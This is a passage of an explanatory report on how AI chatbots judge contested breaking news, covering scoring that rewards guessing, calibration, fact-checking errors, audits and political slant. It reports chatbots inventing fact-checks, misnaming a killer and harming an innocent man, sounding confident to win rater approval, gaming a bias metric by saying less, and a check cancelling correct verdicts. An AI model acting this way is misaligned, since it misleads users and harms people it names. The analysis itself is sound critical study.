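A penalty changes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and "I don't know" scores 0. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, answering has an expected score of

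*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The table applies the rule to the two probabilities from the wire-story example.

| Penalty *L* | Answer only if *p* is above | Expected score at 75% | Expected score at 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.50 | 0.64 |

If a wrong answer carries no penalty, even a guess with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right is worth making. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of 9, it should answer at 96% confidence but not at 75%, so whether it should rule on the car's path depends on whether the three reports were independent.

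Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. They argue that adding a few special tests for false statements won't help much while the main tests still reward guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question's instructions on the main tests, for example "answer only if you are more than 90% confident", and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. One model can then do well at every level of caution, whereas without a stated threshold developers have to choose between a model that answers more and one that errs less.

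Even when a model can search the web, a test with no penalty for wrong answers still rewards guessing if the search finds nothing decisive, as it would on the evening of the shooting.

Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which ranks giving no answer above giving a confident wrong one. A developer that follows this ranking in training but compares finished models on tests that don't penalize wrong answers is working toward conflicting goals. Outsiders can't easily measure how much test scores shape a particular chatbot's answers about news. Xu notes that the paper's argument would predict the underuse of both non-directional labels found in *Cherry-pick Override*, but did not test whether this explanation was correct.

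*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists this explanation with two others: a mathematical result that no language model can avoid false statements on every possible input, and the tendency of human raters to reward answers they agree with. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that false statements are inevitable. A program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood. It would be a poor chatbot, but it shows that a developer can reduce false statements by having a model answer fewer questions. For a breaking event, the developer has to decide how often the model should decline to answer.

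### Putting confidence into words

A model can weigh the evidence well and still express the result badly. If it is 75% confident that a car was heading for an officer, "the car was heading for the officer" is too strong. "Police say the car was heading for the officer, but two witnesses dispute this and no video of the first shot is public" is accurate and more useful than a bare percentage.

Training can push a model towards confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A program trained on those ratings to score the model's answers picks up the same preference, so the model can earn a higher score by sounding sure, even without better evidence. Using another language model to grade the answers makes the problem worse.

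Models have some usable information about their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that larger models' confidence matches their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Further training can weaken this match. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

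Even well-calibrated confidence may not reveal that the evidence is mixed. Xu's panel was well calibrated on claims with one-sided evidence, but it was also highly confident on many claims with conflicting evidence. Xu then tried to detect doubt in gpt-oss-120b from the probability it assigned to its verdict word, which never fell below 0.9999 in 279 answers. The model had written out its reasoning first, so the verdict word only repeated a decision it had already written down. Near-certainty about the next word therefore doesn't measure how strong the evidence is.

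### Finding the step that failed

Pavlíček and colleagues traced where errors arose in a whole fact-checking system, which an overall accuracy score can't show. The system used a model with 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, to judge 293 claims from AVeriTeC and two datasets based on Wikipedia. In one condition it searched small collections that held only the annotators' evidence. In the other it searched about 20 million Wikipedia passages or large archives of web pages.

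With the small collections, a single search gave the model the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 62 of those 228 claims wrong. In 56 of those 62 cases, the model already had the complete evidence, so more searching could not have fixed the errors.

With the large collections, the system got 90 of the 228 wrong:

| What went wrong | Small collections | Large collections |
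|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| Search did not find it | 0 | 28 |
| System found it but dropped it before judgement | 2 | 3 |
| Software failure | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong verdict with complete evidence | 56 | 20 |

The columns are not fully comparable. For AVeriTeC claims in the large collections, "complete" means only that the model received some passage from every page the annotators had cited, not necessarily the right one. When a page was missing, its absence may not have caused the error, since another page might have been enough.

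More elaborate searching helped little. With the small collections, methods that used follow-up questions or let the model plan its own search needed two to nine times as many model calls as a single search and were no more accurate. With the large collections, a simple follow-up method gained at best one to four percentage points, in one run, whereas the single search's accuracy had fallen by 17 to 29 points with the move to larger collections. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, a model that planned its own searches scored 1.5 points below a single search, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

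The system was sometimes too cautious. With the small collections, it answered "not enough information" for 33 claims that it should have supported or refuted, despite having complete evidence. In 15 cases the model itself gave that answer. In the other 18 the model reached a verdict, but automatic checks cancelled it. One check looked for words such as "declared" or "according to" and tested whether the evidence established who had spoken. It cancelled ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. One of the claims was "35% of revenue goes to states", where the software had mistaken "states" for a verb.

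A rule like that would apply constantly to breaking news, where much of the evidence is what someone said. The model was also reluctant to consider a claim refuted on the grounds that it came from a satirical or fake news site. If the rumour that protesters staged the shooting had started on such a site, the model might therefore have treated it as an open question.

Another error occurred after the model had reasoned correctly about a claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The model found the passage saying that the holiday does honour them and concluded that this refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic check detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. The error would have looked like a failed search to anyone who saw only the final verdict.

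The same model became too decisive when it had more to read. Of the 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information", it got 49 right with the small collections but only 14 with the large ones, where its errors were almost always rulings for one side. The small collections had contained nothing on the subject of 39 of those claims, while the full Wikipedia had related pages. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether some of the new verdicts were justified. But a model that finds plenty of text on a subject and rules on a point the text leaves open would do badly on the first evening after a shooting, when every news site is covering the story without having the recording.

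The study is a limited guide to breaking news. It used one small model to search fixed collections, whereas coverage of a shooting changes by the hour. It did not search the open web or include pages written to mislead.

Models also sometimes gave different verdicts when asked the same question. When the researchers repeated the single search on the small collections, the model received the same request as before for each of the 293 claims but changed its verdict on 20. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same instructions and evidence, and the verdicts differed on 62 of 279 claims. Someone who asks a chatbot about the shooting may therefore get a different verdict from the one in another user's screenshot.

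## How chatbots have ruled on real disputed events

For about an hour after Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential race on July 21, 2024, almost all of the popular chatbots either told users he was still running or declined to answer, according to The Washington Post's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots* (2024). Hours after the shooting at Donald Trump's rally eight days earlier, Perplexity had replied that there were "no reports of Trump or anyone else being shot or injured". ChatGPT dismissed talk of an assassination attempt as misinformation and was still denying it five hours after the shooting, but it answered correctly by the next day.

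Other refusals that summer also happened because companies blocked certain topics, as Google did. Microsoft's Copilot confirmed almost immediately that Biden had dropped out, but would not say who was running for president. Meta's assistant wrote an accurate answer naming J.D. Vance as Trump's running mate, then deleted it and linked to voting information. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* records that Gemini also often declined questions about that month's British general election.

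### From declining to answering

A year later, the refusals had almost disappeared. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten leading chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots on false claims then spreading. For the 2025 audit, it chose ten claims and wrote three prompts for each. Euronews (2025) describes these as a neutral prompt, a leading one that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious one meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

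| Result | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Rejected the false claim (the remainder) | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard's headline finding was that false answers nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, but correct answers rose too. Whether the chatbots improved depends again on the penalty for a false answer. If a correct answer earns one point and no answer earns none, the 2025 chatbots score higher when there is no penalty, by 65 points to 51. With a penalty of one point, the 2024 chatbots score higher, by 33 to 30. The scores are equal at a penalty of about 0.8 points.

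Chatbots answering more often explains only part of the rise, because the share of false answers among the questions they answered also went from 26% to 35%. NewsGuard blames web search, which let the models read unreliable sites, including some that Russian disinformation operations had filled with false stories. The questions that chatbots used to decline may also have been harder.

Comparing two single months can mislead, however, because each audit uses new claims. In NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), 20% of answers repeated a false claim, and a month later the figure was 35%. It was just over 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Rates also varied widely between chatbots. In August 2025, they ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's chatbot, with ChatGPT at 40%, according to The Decoder. Each of those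 rates is based on 30 answers, from three prompts for each of ten claims.

### A fake airport in a real war

In June 2025, while Israel and Iran were bombing each other, X users asked Grok which of the videos in their feeds were real. DFRLab, a group that investigates online disinformation, studied the first days of the fighting in *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). It found that Grok had published about 450,000 posts between June 12 and 15. DFRLab used a language model to identify the posts about the conflict, nearly 130,000 in all, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification. These counts are good evidence of how people used Grok, but the report's error rate comes from a much smaller sample, Grok's 312 replies about one video.

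An AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, presented as Ben Gurion Airport in Tel Aviv, reached 6.8 million views. The damage was plausible because Iran had struck Israel and a Houthi missile had hit the airport in May. Grok told the man who posted the video that it was "likely fabricated". It told other users the damage was real, sometimes within a minute of denying it. Some of its replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran and cited lettering that did not appear in the video.

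31% of Grok's replies accepted that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport before X attached a community note, a correction written and approved by volunteers. Grok began citing the note about a minute after it appeared and used it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, but a few later replies still called the video real. The wrong replies helped anyone who wanted Iran's retaliation to look devastating. But because Grok contradicted itself, a consistent preference for Iran probably doesn't explain them.

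In another case, Grok accepted an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings as real, partly because CBS News, Newsweek and CNN had reported real strikes. Those reports were poor evidence that the video was genuine, because people post fake footage of real attacks as well as genuine footage.

Grok was more careful about a post claiming that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. The man who posted it had made the same claim earlier as an April Fool's joke. DFRLab examined more than 170 replies, and in all of them Grok said it could not verify the claim.

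### Two real crowds, wrongly dated

On October 18, 2025, protesters against the Trump administration held "No Kings" rallies across the United States. MSNBC showed aerial footage of a very large crowd in Boston. Grok repeatedly told X users that the footage was from 2017, which would have meant the network was exaggerating the protest's size. It cited "multiple fact-checks" that did not exist, as the debunking site ThatsNonsense notes in *Grok inspired Misinformation* (2025).

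The evidence to settle the question was available the same day. Jacobson and Tuquero (2025), in *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017*, confirmed that the footage had aired at about 11:35 that morning and that four Boston-area stations had broadcast similar views. A firm ruling was therefore reasonable, but Grok's was wrong, and it corrected itself two days later. By then Cruz, a Republican senator, had accused Democrats of passing off an old video, though Jacobson and Tuquero do not establish that he got the idea from Grok.

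BBC Verify's Thomas Copeland reported on the error, and The Alaska Current (2025) quotes his account of its likely source, a community note that an experimental AI program had proposed and nobody had approved. The note linked to three pages about protests in Boston in 2017, none of which supported the claim about the footage. Community notes had made Grok more accurate in June, but in October Grok apparently treated a draft as an approved correction. Users then shared screenshots of Grok and the draft together, as if they were two sources.

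Grok had made almost the same mistake about a right-wing crowd five weeks earlier. On September 13, 2025, the "Unite the Kingdom" rally, led by the anti-immigration activist Tommy Robinson, filled part of central London. When the Metropolitan Police posted a video of the crowd, Grok claimed it showed a 2020 anti-lockdown protest in Trafalgar Square. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025) places the video on Whitehall on the day of the rally.

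In both cases, Grok misdated current footage of a real crowd. These errors count against the idea that it misdates only one side's crowds, but two cases can't show that it treats both sides equally. It is also harder to tell which side the London mistake helped, because the video came from the police.

### The killing of Charlie Kirk

A gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university on September 10, 2025. Officials soon confirmed the death, and genuine video of the shooting was circulating, but the public did not yet know who had fired. Grok often cast doubt on the death and named a killer, when a careful chatbot would have confirmed the death and declined to name anyone.

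Grok treated the genuine video of Kirk's killing as a joke and assured users that he "handles roasts like a pro", according to Futurism. It later accepted that he was dead, then reversed itself and called him "alive and active". According to The Blaze, Grok also described reports about his condition as conflicting after officials had confirmed his death. The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025) reports that Perplexity's X account claimed a day after the killing that Kirk was "still alive".

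CBS News found ten posts in which Grok gave the wrong name for Kirk's killer before the authorities named the suspect, Tyler Robinson. Grok's later posts acknowledged the mistake, but the wrong name and face were already spreading. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1205* describes one man whom chatbots reportedly accused of the killing and described as a Utah Democrat. That error harmed an innocent man and, by association, his party, whereas denying Kirk's death did not obviously help anyone.

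Naming a suspect that early would have been wrong even if the name had turned out to be correct, because Grok had no good evidence. The evidence that now points to Robinson came from investigators and includes, according to PolitiFact, surveillance footage, ballistics tracing, written confessions and matching DNA.

### Old knowledge and political slant

In January 2026, four months after Charlie Kirk was assassinated, ChatGPT generated an answer that nobody of that name had ever been assassinated and that there was no credible evidence of such a killing. The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, publicised the answer, and Fox News reported it among complaints that chatbots lean left. Conservatives were understandably offended by the denial that one of their leaders had been murdered.

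However, outdated knowledge is the more likely cause. In the same month, ChatGPT also denied that Nicolás Maduro had been captured, an event too recent for its training data. Those two cases by themselves could suggest partisan bias, since the capture was a success for a Republican president. But ChatGPT had also said Biden was still in the 2024 race after he withdrew, and it made similar mistakes on subjects in which neither American party had a stake.

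*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC, reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all named Pope Francis as the current pope in late May 2025, more than a month after he died. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. ChatGPT also described Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office. Old training data or old web pages would explain these errors, but a preference for the American left does not.

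Political slant could still affect whether the software searches, if it treats surprising news from one side as more suspicious than surprising news from the other. The Kirk denial is poor evidence of such a slant, which an outsider could detect only by comparing the software's searches on matched events from both sides.

Outdated knowledge cannot explain another complaint about the same killing. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, asked chatbots to name a recent American assassination "motivated by right-wing ideology". ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all gave Kirk's murder as the main example. They plainly had information about the event but gave the wrong motive, blaming the right for the murder of a conservative. The question may be partly at fault, because it assumes that a recent case exists, and Kirk's killing was the most prominent recent assassination. Asking the same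 chatbots for an assassination motivated by left-wing ideology would help test this. If they gave Kirk's killing again, they were probably just supplying the best-known case. If they declined to answer only the second question, political slant would be the better explanation.

A third complaint was about omission. During the 2026 campaign, Fox News asked chatbots for the latest major developments involving Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine. The network had just reported on his deleted Reddit posts, including one that appeared to mock a wounded American soldier. Gemini listed four favourable developments before vaguely mentioning "scrutiny" of his online past. ChatGPT mentioned the posts but focused on how Republicans were using them. Claude mentioned an older post in which Platner called himself a communist but left out the newer stories. Grok credited the Fox report.

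Claude cited a magazine profile of Platner published only the day before, so the chatbots' answers about him were not simply out of date. Fox News did not identify a false statement in them. The complaint is about informational bias, which one question about one candidate cannot establish. Making the same request about a Republican with a comparable scandal would show whether the chatbots treat one party's scandals more gently.

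### The 2026 midterms

Chatbots also often gave wrong answers to voters' simpler questions before the US elections of November 3, 2026. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a study that tested seven chatbots with real voters' questions. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, according to a summary of the story in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

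Claude had the lowest published rate of false answers in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit and the highest error rate in this one. The results do not conflict, because the models changed in between and the two tests measure different abilities. A chatbot can reject a hoax because the story sounds wrong, but last year's registration deadline sounds as plausible as this year's. In one example, Claude gave deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, a mistake that could keep a supporter of either party from voting.

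In NPR's test of five chatbots, four listed candidates to vote for when pushed, a failure of neutrality training on matters of opinion.

Other studies published higher error rates, but they counted different things. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides with error rates "as high as 48 percent", which is the top of a range, not an average. In May, the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI also reported a 90% failure rate, but that figure combines inaccuracy, bias and poor choice of sources, so an accurate answer could count as a failure if it cited a source Forum AI disliked.

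### Falsehood and premature confidence

A chatbot can fail on a contested breaking event by stating something false, or by ruling before the evidence justifies it. Most audits can detect only the first kind of failure. NewsGuard's audits use only provably false claims, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, so a program that replied "that is false" to every question would get a perfect score. NewsGuard also counts declining to answer as a failure, which is sensible for a proven hoax but would be wrong on the first evening after a shooting.

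The same limit applies to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the most encouraging of the audits. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread, and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In mid-July they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six corrected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

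NPR also checked ordinary search engines and counted a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed most of the time. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers counted as failures had given useful context.

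NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

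The stories in that test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so many were months old, and fact-checkers had already examined them. Judging them was much easier than judging a claim an hour after it appears. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR consulted, has found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful, as is often the case in the first hours.

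The EBU and BBC study covered news in general. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, then rated 2,709 answers. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

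Broadcasters have a stake in these results because chatbots may draw readers away from their sites. Each prompt also asked the chatbot to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which few ordinary users do. The tested models are old, though the EBU was still citing the study in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The BBC found significant problems in 37% of its own share of the answers, down from 51% in an earlier round.

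The chatbots in the EBU study declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, and the study gives examples of premature confidence. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled a gap with explanation where a good reporter would have written "we don't know". The study did not score such cases separately, so it cannot show how common they are.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* comes closer to measuring confidence. The charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026, collecting 1,540 answers from each. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The transparency score includes whether the chatbot communicated its uncertainty.

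Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots repeatedly presented old figures as current and rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout it. Repeating the questions daily also exposed contradictions that a single test would miss. A consistency score would need careful interpretation on a developing story, though, because a good answer should change when the evidence changes.

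In a separate analysis in August 2026, Full Fact got misinformation from chatbots about claims it had already checked. The analysis covered fake images and false claims about subjects such as wars and the royal family. Several models had also given misinformation before the fact-checks appeared.

| Audit | Evidence about falsehood | Evidence about premature confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard's regular audits | How often chatbots repeat a proven falsehood | None |
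| NPR and NewsGuard | How often chatbots debunk a false story | Whether the doubt comes first or late in the answer |
| EBU and BBC | Journalists' ratings of accuracy and sourcing | Examples and a count of refusals |
| Full Fact's benchmark | Scores for factuality and timeliness | Part of the transparency score |
| Full Fact's August analysis | Misinformation before and after a fact-check | None |
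| DFRLab | How often Grok accepted one fake video | Contradictory replies, and one claim on which Grok withheld judgement |

How well Grok did in its replies about General Qaani depends on the measure used. DFRLab credited Grok for replying "I cannot verify this", but a NewsGuard audit would probably have counted that reply as a non-response, and so as a failure.

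## How accurate answers can still favour one side

An answer about a contested event can be free of false statements and still lead readers to one side's conclusion. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) separates two kinds of slant in news articles. Lexical bias comes from wording, and an editor can often remove it by changing a few words. Informational bias comes from which facts a writer includes, stresses or leaves out, so rewording does not remove it.

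Fan and colleagues compared how Fox News, The New York Times and HuffPost covered the same 100 events. Annotators marked 1,727 slanted passages, and 72% of them were informational. Nearly half of the informational bias was in quotations, where reporters can let someone else make the point. The annotators often disagreed at first, partly because some mistook a policy they disliked for bias against the politician who supported it. When they could not agree whether a detail was relevant, they checked whether the other outlets had also reported it.

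### Two accurate answers about the shooting

On the first evening after the invented shooting, a user asks a chatbot what happened outside city hall. Every statement in the following answer is true, but the answer favours the officer:

> A driver died in an officer-involved shooting at a protest outside city hall this evening. The police chief said that the driver had steered at the officer, and some politicians described the shooting as self-defence. Two witnesses claim that the car was turning away, but no public video shows the first shot.

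An equally accurate answer favours the driver:

> A police officer shot a driver dead outside city hall this evening, firing three times into the car. Two witnesses said the car was turning away to leave, and some politicians called the shooting murder. The police chief, who was not there, claims the driver steered at the officer, but the police have not released the officer's body-camera recording.

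| Device | In the answer that favours the officer | In the answer that favours the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of facts | Leaves out the three shots, the chief's absence and the unreleased recording | Leaves out that no public video shows the first shot |
| Order and emphasis | Police account first, witnesses last | Witnesses first, police account last |
| Loaded terms | "Officer-involved shooting" | "Shot a driver dead" |
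| Verbs of attribution | The chief "said", the witnesses "claim" | The witnesses "said", the chief "claims" |
| Choice of sources | Only politicians who call it self-defence | Only politicians who call it murder |
| Burden of proof | Expects video from the witnesses but not from the chief | Expects a recording from the police but nothing more from the witnesses |

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, list 38 devices of this sort. They point out that each may be defensible on its own and the slant may show only across many answers. For example, "claims" can be the right verb for a statement with little support. Their list also includes false balance, which means giving unequal arguments equal weight, so treating the two accounts identically does not always remove the slant.

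Omitting that the chief was absent favours the officer, but mentioning it favours the driver unless the answer adds that the chief may have watched the recording.

### How much wording and facts move readers

In *Officer-Involved* (2025), Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues tested some of this wording on 2,402 adults in the United States. Everyone read about the same real police killing, but the wording varied. Some versions began "A police officer killed a 52-year-old man". When the story instead called the event an "officer-involved shooting" and never said outright that an officer had killed the man, the share of readers who held the officer morally responsible was 9 percentage points lower. The passive "was killed by a police officer" made no significant difference.

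Some readers also learned that the man "was reportedly armed". This also lowered the share by 9 points, and it reduced support for punishing the officer more than twice as much as the vaguer wording did. A weapon is relevant to whether the officer was justified, and a relevant fact isn't slanted just because it changes readers' minds. Including it favours one side when the writer leaves out an equally relevant fact that supports the other.

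Moreno-Medina and colleagues also found that US television news obscured who had done the killing in 35.6% of stories about police killings, compared with 28.8% of stories about other homicides. Their evidence suggests that police departments' own statements are a likely source of this wording. A chatbot that reads pages based on such a statement could repeat the department's wording along with its account.

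Framing can also work against the police. A researcher writing in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, showed nearly 2,500 adults four newspaper headlines each. People who saw headlines about race, or about protest and reform, were about 7 points less likely to approve of legally reasonable force than people who saw unrelated headlines. Both liberals and conservatives became less approving.

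### Tracing slanted facts into answers

A model that searches the web has to choose which facts to use from the pages it reads. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, built a benchmark called PoliFrameQA to measure which slanted facts models select. It pairs each of 1,907 questions about US political news with a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning article on the same issue, as rated by AllSides, an organisation that classifies news outlets. Lai and colleagues kept a question only if each article alone contained enough information to answer it.

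GPT-4o mini answered each question three times, using a different article each time. Lai and colleagues then had a model split these reference answers into about 71,400 atomic facts, short statements that each make one checkable point. They labelled a fact "shared" if either of the other two answers made the same point, even in different words, and "stance-specific" if neither did. They compared each stance-specific fact with the other two answers and labelled it "biased" if including it could sway readers and "neutral" if not. About 47,000 facts were shared, 19,200 were stance-specific and neutral, and 5,200 were biased.

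In the invented case, all three articles would report that the driver died, so that fact would be shared. If only the left-leaning article mentioned that the police chief was not there, that fact would be stance-specific, and someone would have to judge whether it was biased, even though it was true.

The model being tested reads all three articles and writes one answer, which gets three kinds of score:

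- Coverage = shared and neutral facts that the answer includes ÷ all shared and neutral facts
- BiasRatio = biased facts that the answer includes ÷ all facts in the answer
- Stance-specific score = one side's biased facts that the answer includes ÷ all of that side's biased facts

Suppose the three articles yield 20 shared and neutral facts, plus two biased facts from the left, one from the centre and two from the right. An answer contains 12 facts, made up of 10 of the 20 shared and neutral facts and both of the left's biased facts. Its Coverage is 10/20, or 50%, and its BiasRatio is 2/12, or about 17%. Its stance-specific score is 100% for the left and 0% for the centre and right, so it amplifies the left's slant.

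On the full benchmark, four small open models reproduced between 49% and 61% of each side's biased facts. All four reproduced more of the right's facts than the centre's, but only by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. When Lai and colleagues had three of the models answer 100 questions again, the gap changed direction between runs for two of them.

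They also compared older and newer models on 500 of the questions. The table gives the share of each side's biased facts that the models reproduced, with a margin of error of 5 to 6 points.

| Model | Year | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 51% | 52% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 41% | 47% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 46% | 51% | 54% |
| Qwen2 7B | 2024 | 60% | 61% | 60% |
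| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 46% | 53% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2024 | 54% | 66% | 62% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 55% | 64% | 58% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2025 | 51% | 65% | 64% |

In four of the six newer models, biased facts from the centre overtook those from the right as the most used. All six used those from the left least, which does not fit the common complaint that chatbots favour the left. But every prompt gave the articles in the same order, with the left-leaning one first, so the models may have used the later articles more because of their position. Shuffling the articles would test whether order explains the result.

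Increasing model size did not reduce bias. All three stance-specific scores rose from the smaller to the larger version of both Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. BiasRatio stayed between about 8% and 12% across all eight models, none of which is a leading chatbot today.

### Why the remedies removed useful facts

Lai and colleagues tried four remedies on Llama 2 and Qwen2. Two changed only the prompt. One prompt explained left, centre and right reporting and asked for balance, and the other briefly asked for neutrality. The other two remedies used pairs of answers graded for bias to train the model, either through reinforcement learning (on Llama 2 only) or through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on the pairs.

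Every remedy lowered BiasRatio, and every one lowered Coverage too. The changes were largest with DPO:

| Model | BiasRatio before | BiasRatio after DPO | Coverage before | Coverage after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.9% | 2.6% | 45% | 23% |
| Qwen2 7B | 10.0% | 2.4% | 54% | 21% |

Lai and colleagues conclude that the remedies worked mostly by shortening answers rather than by filtering out slanted facts. DPO favoured answers with fewer biased facts but did not reward the model for keeping useful ones, so the model could easily improve by saying less. A chatbot trained this way might omit both the chief's absence and the unreleased recording from its account of the shooting.

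However, shortening can't be the whole explanation. If the 12-fact answer in the example lost half of its useful facts and half of its biased ones, its BiasRatio would still be 17% and its score for the left would fall to 50%. Instead, after DPO, BiasRatio fell sharply and all three stance-specific scores rose for both models. Part of this mismatch may arise because the averages cover somewhat different sets of questions, but the mismatch still makes the improvement in BiasRatio hard to interpret.

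The labels are uncertain too. Five people judged almost every one of 594 stance-specific facts and agreed moderately on which were biased, with a kappa of 0.46 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Stricter versions of kappa gave 0.24 to 0.30. An automatic detector labelled the full benchmark, and its agreement with the majority of annotators was 0.45, slightly higher than a single annotator's agreement with the others (0.35).

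The detector is instructed to give direct quotations a low bias score unless the article frames them in a loaded way. Fan and colleagues found almost half of informational bias inside quotations, so PoliFrameQA may miss much of it. An article that quoted only the politicians who called the shooting self-defence could pass as neutral.

### Summaries that sound centrist

Models are also poor at recognising slant. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, had nine models label 12,000 news articles as left, right or centre, with equal numbers of each. The most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the AllSides labels 48% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. All the commercial models labelled too many articles as centrist.

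The same models then summarised 1,000 other articles, with instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning, and Gemini 3 Pro labelled the results. When GPT-5 was told to lean left, Gemini labelled 89% of its summaries left, but when GPT-5 was told to lean right, Gemini labelled only about 60% of them right. For Grok 4, the figures were 95% and 83%. Gemini labelled most of the summaries that missed their target as "centre".

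The models may write weaker right-leaning summaries, or Gemini may be worse at recognising them. Because Gemini was the only judge, the study's results don't distinguish between these explanations. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training pushes models towards cautious, centrist language, but they did not compare models with and without that training.

When the commercial models were required to be faithful, their summaries received the same label as the original article only 41% to 44% of the time. Summarising may have removed some of the slant, but these figures cannot show that, because Gemini also disagreed with most of the AllSides labels when it read the full articles. A "centre" label doesn't prove that a summary is balanced either, since a calmly worded summary of the shooting might well get one even if it left out the witnesses.

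### Credible sources with left-leaning audiences

Slant can also enter through the choice of sources, before a model chooses any facts. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale. Without web search, the standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 on a measure that counts all six ratings equally. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50. Summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised the best score to 0.90, but each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so a model mainly had to find the right summary and copy its verdict.

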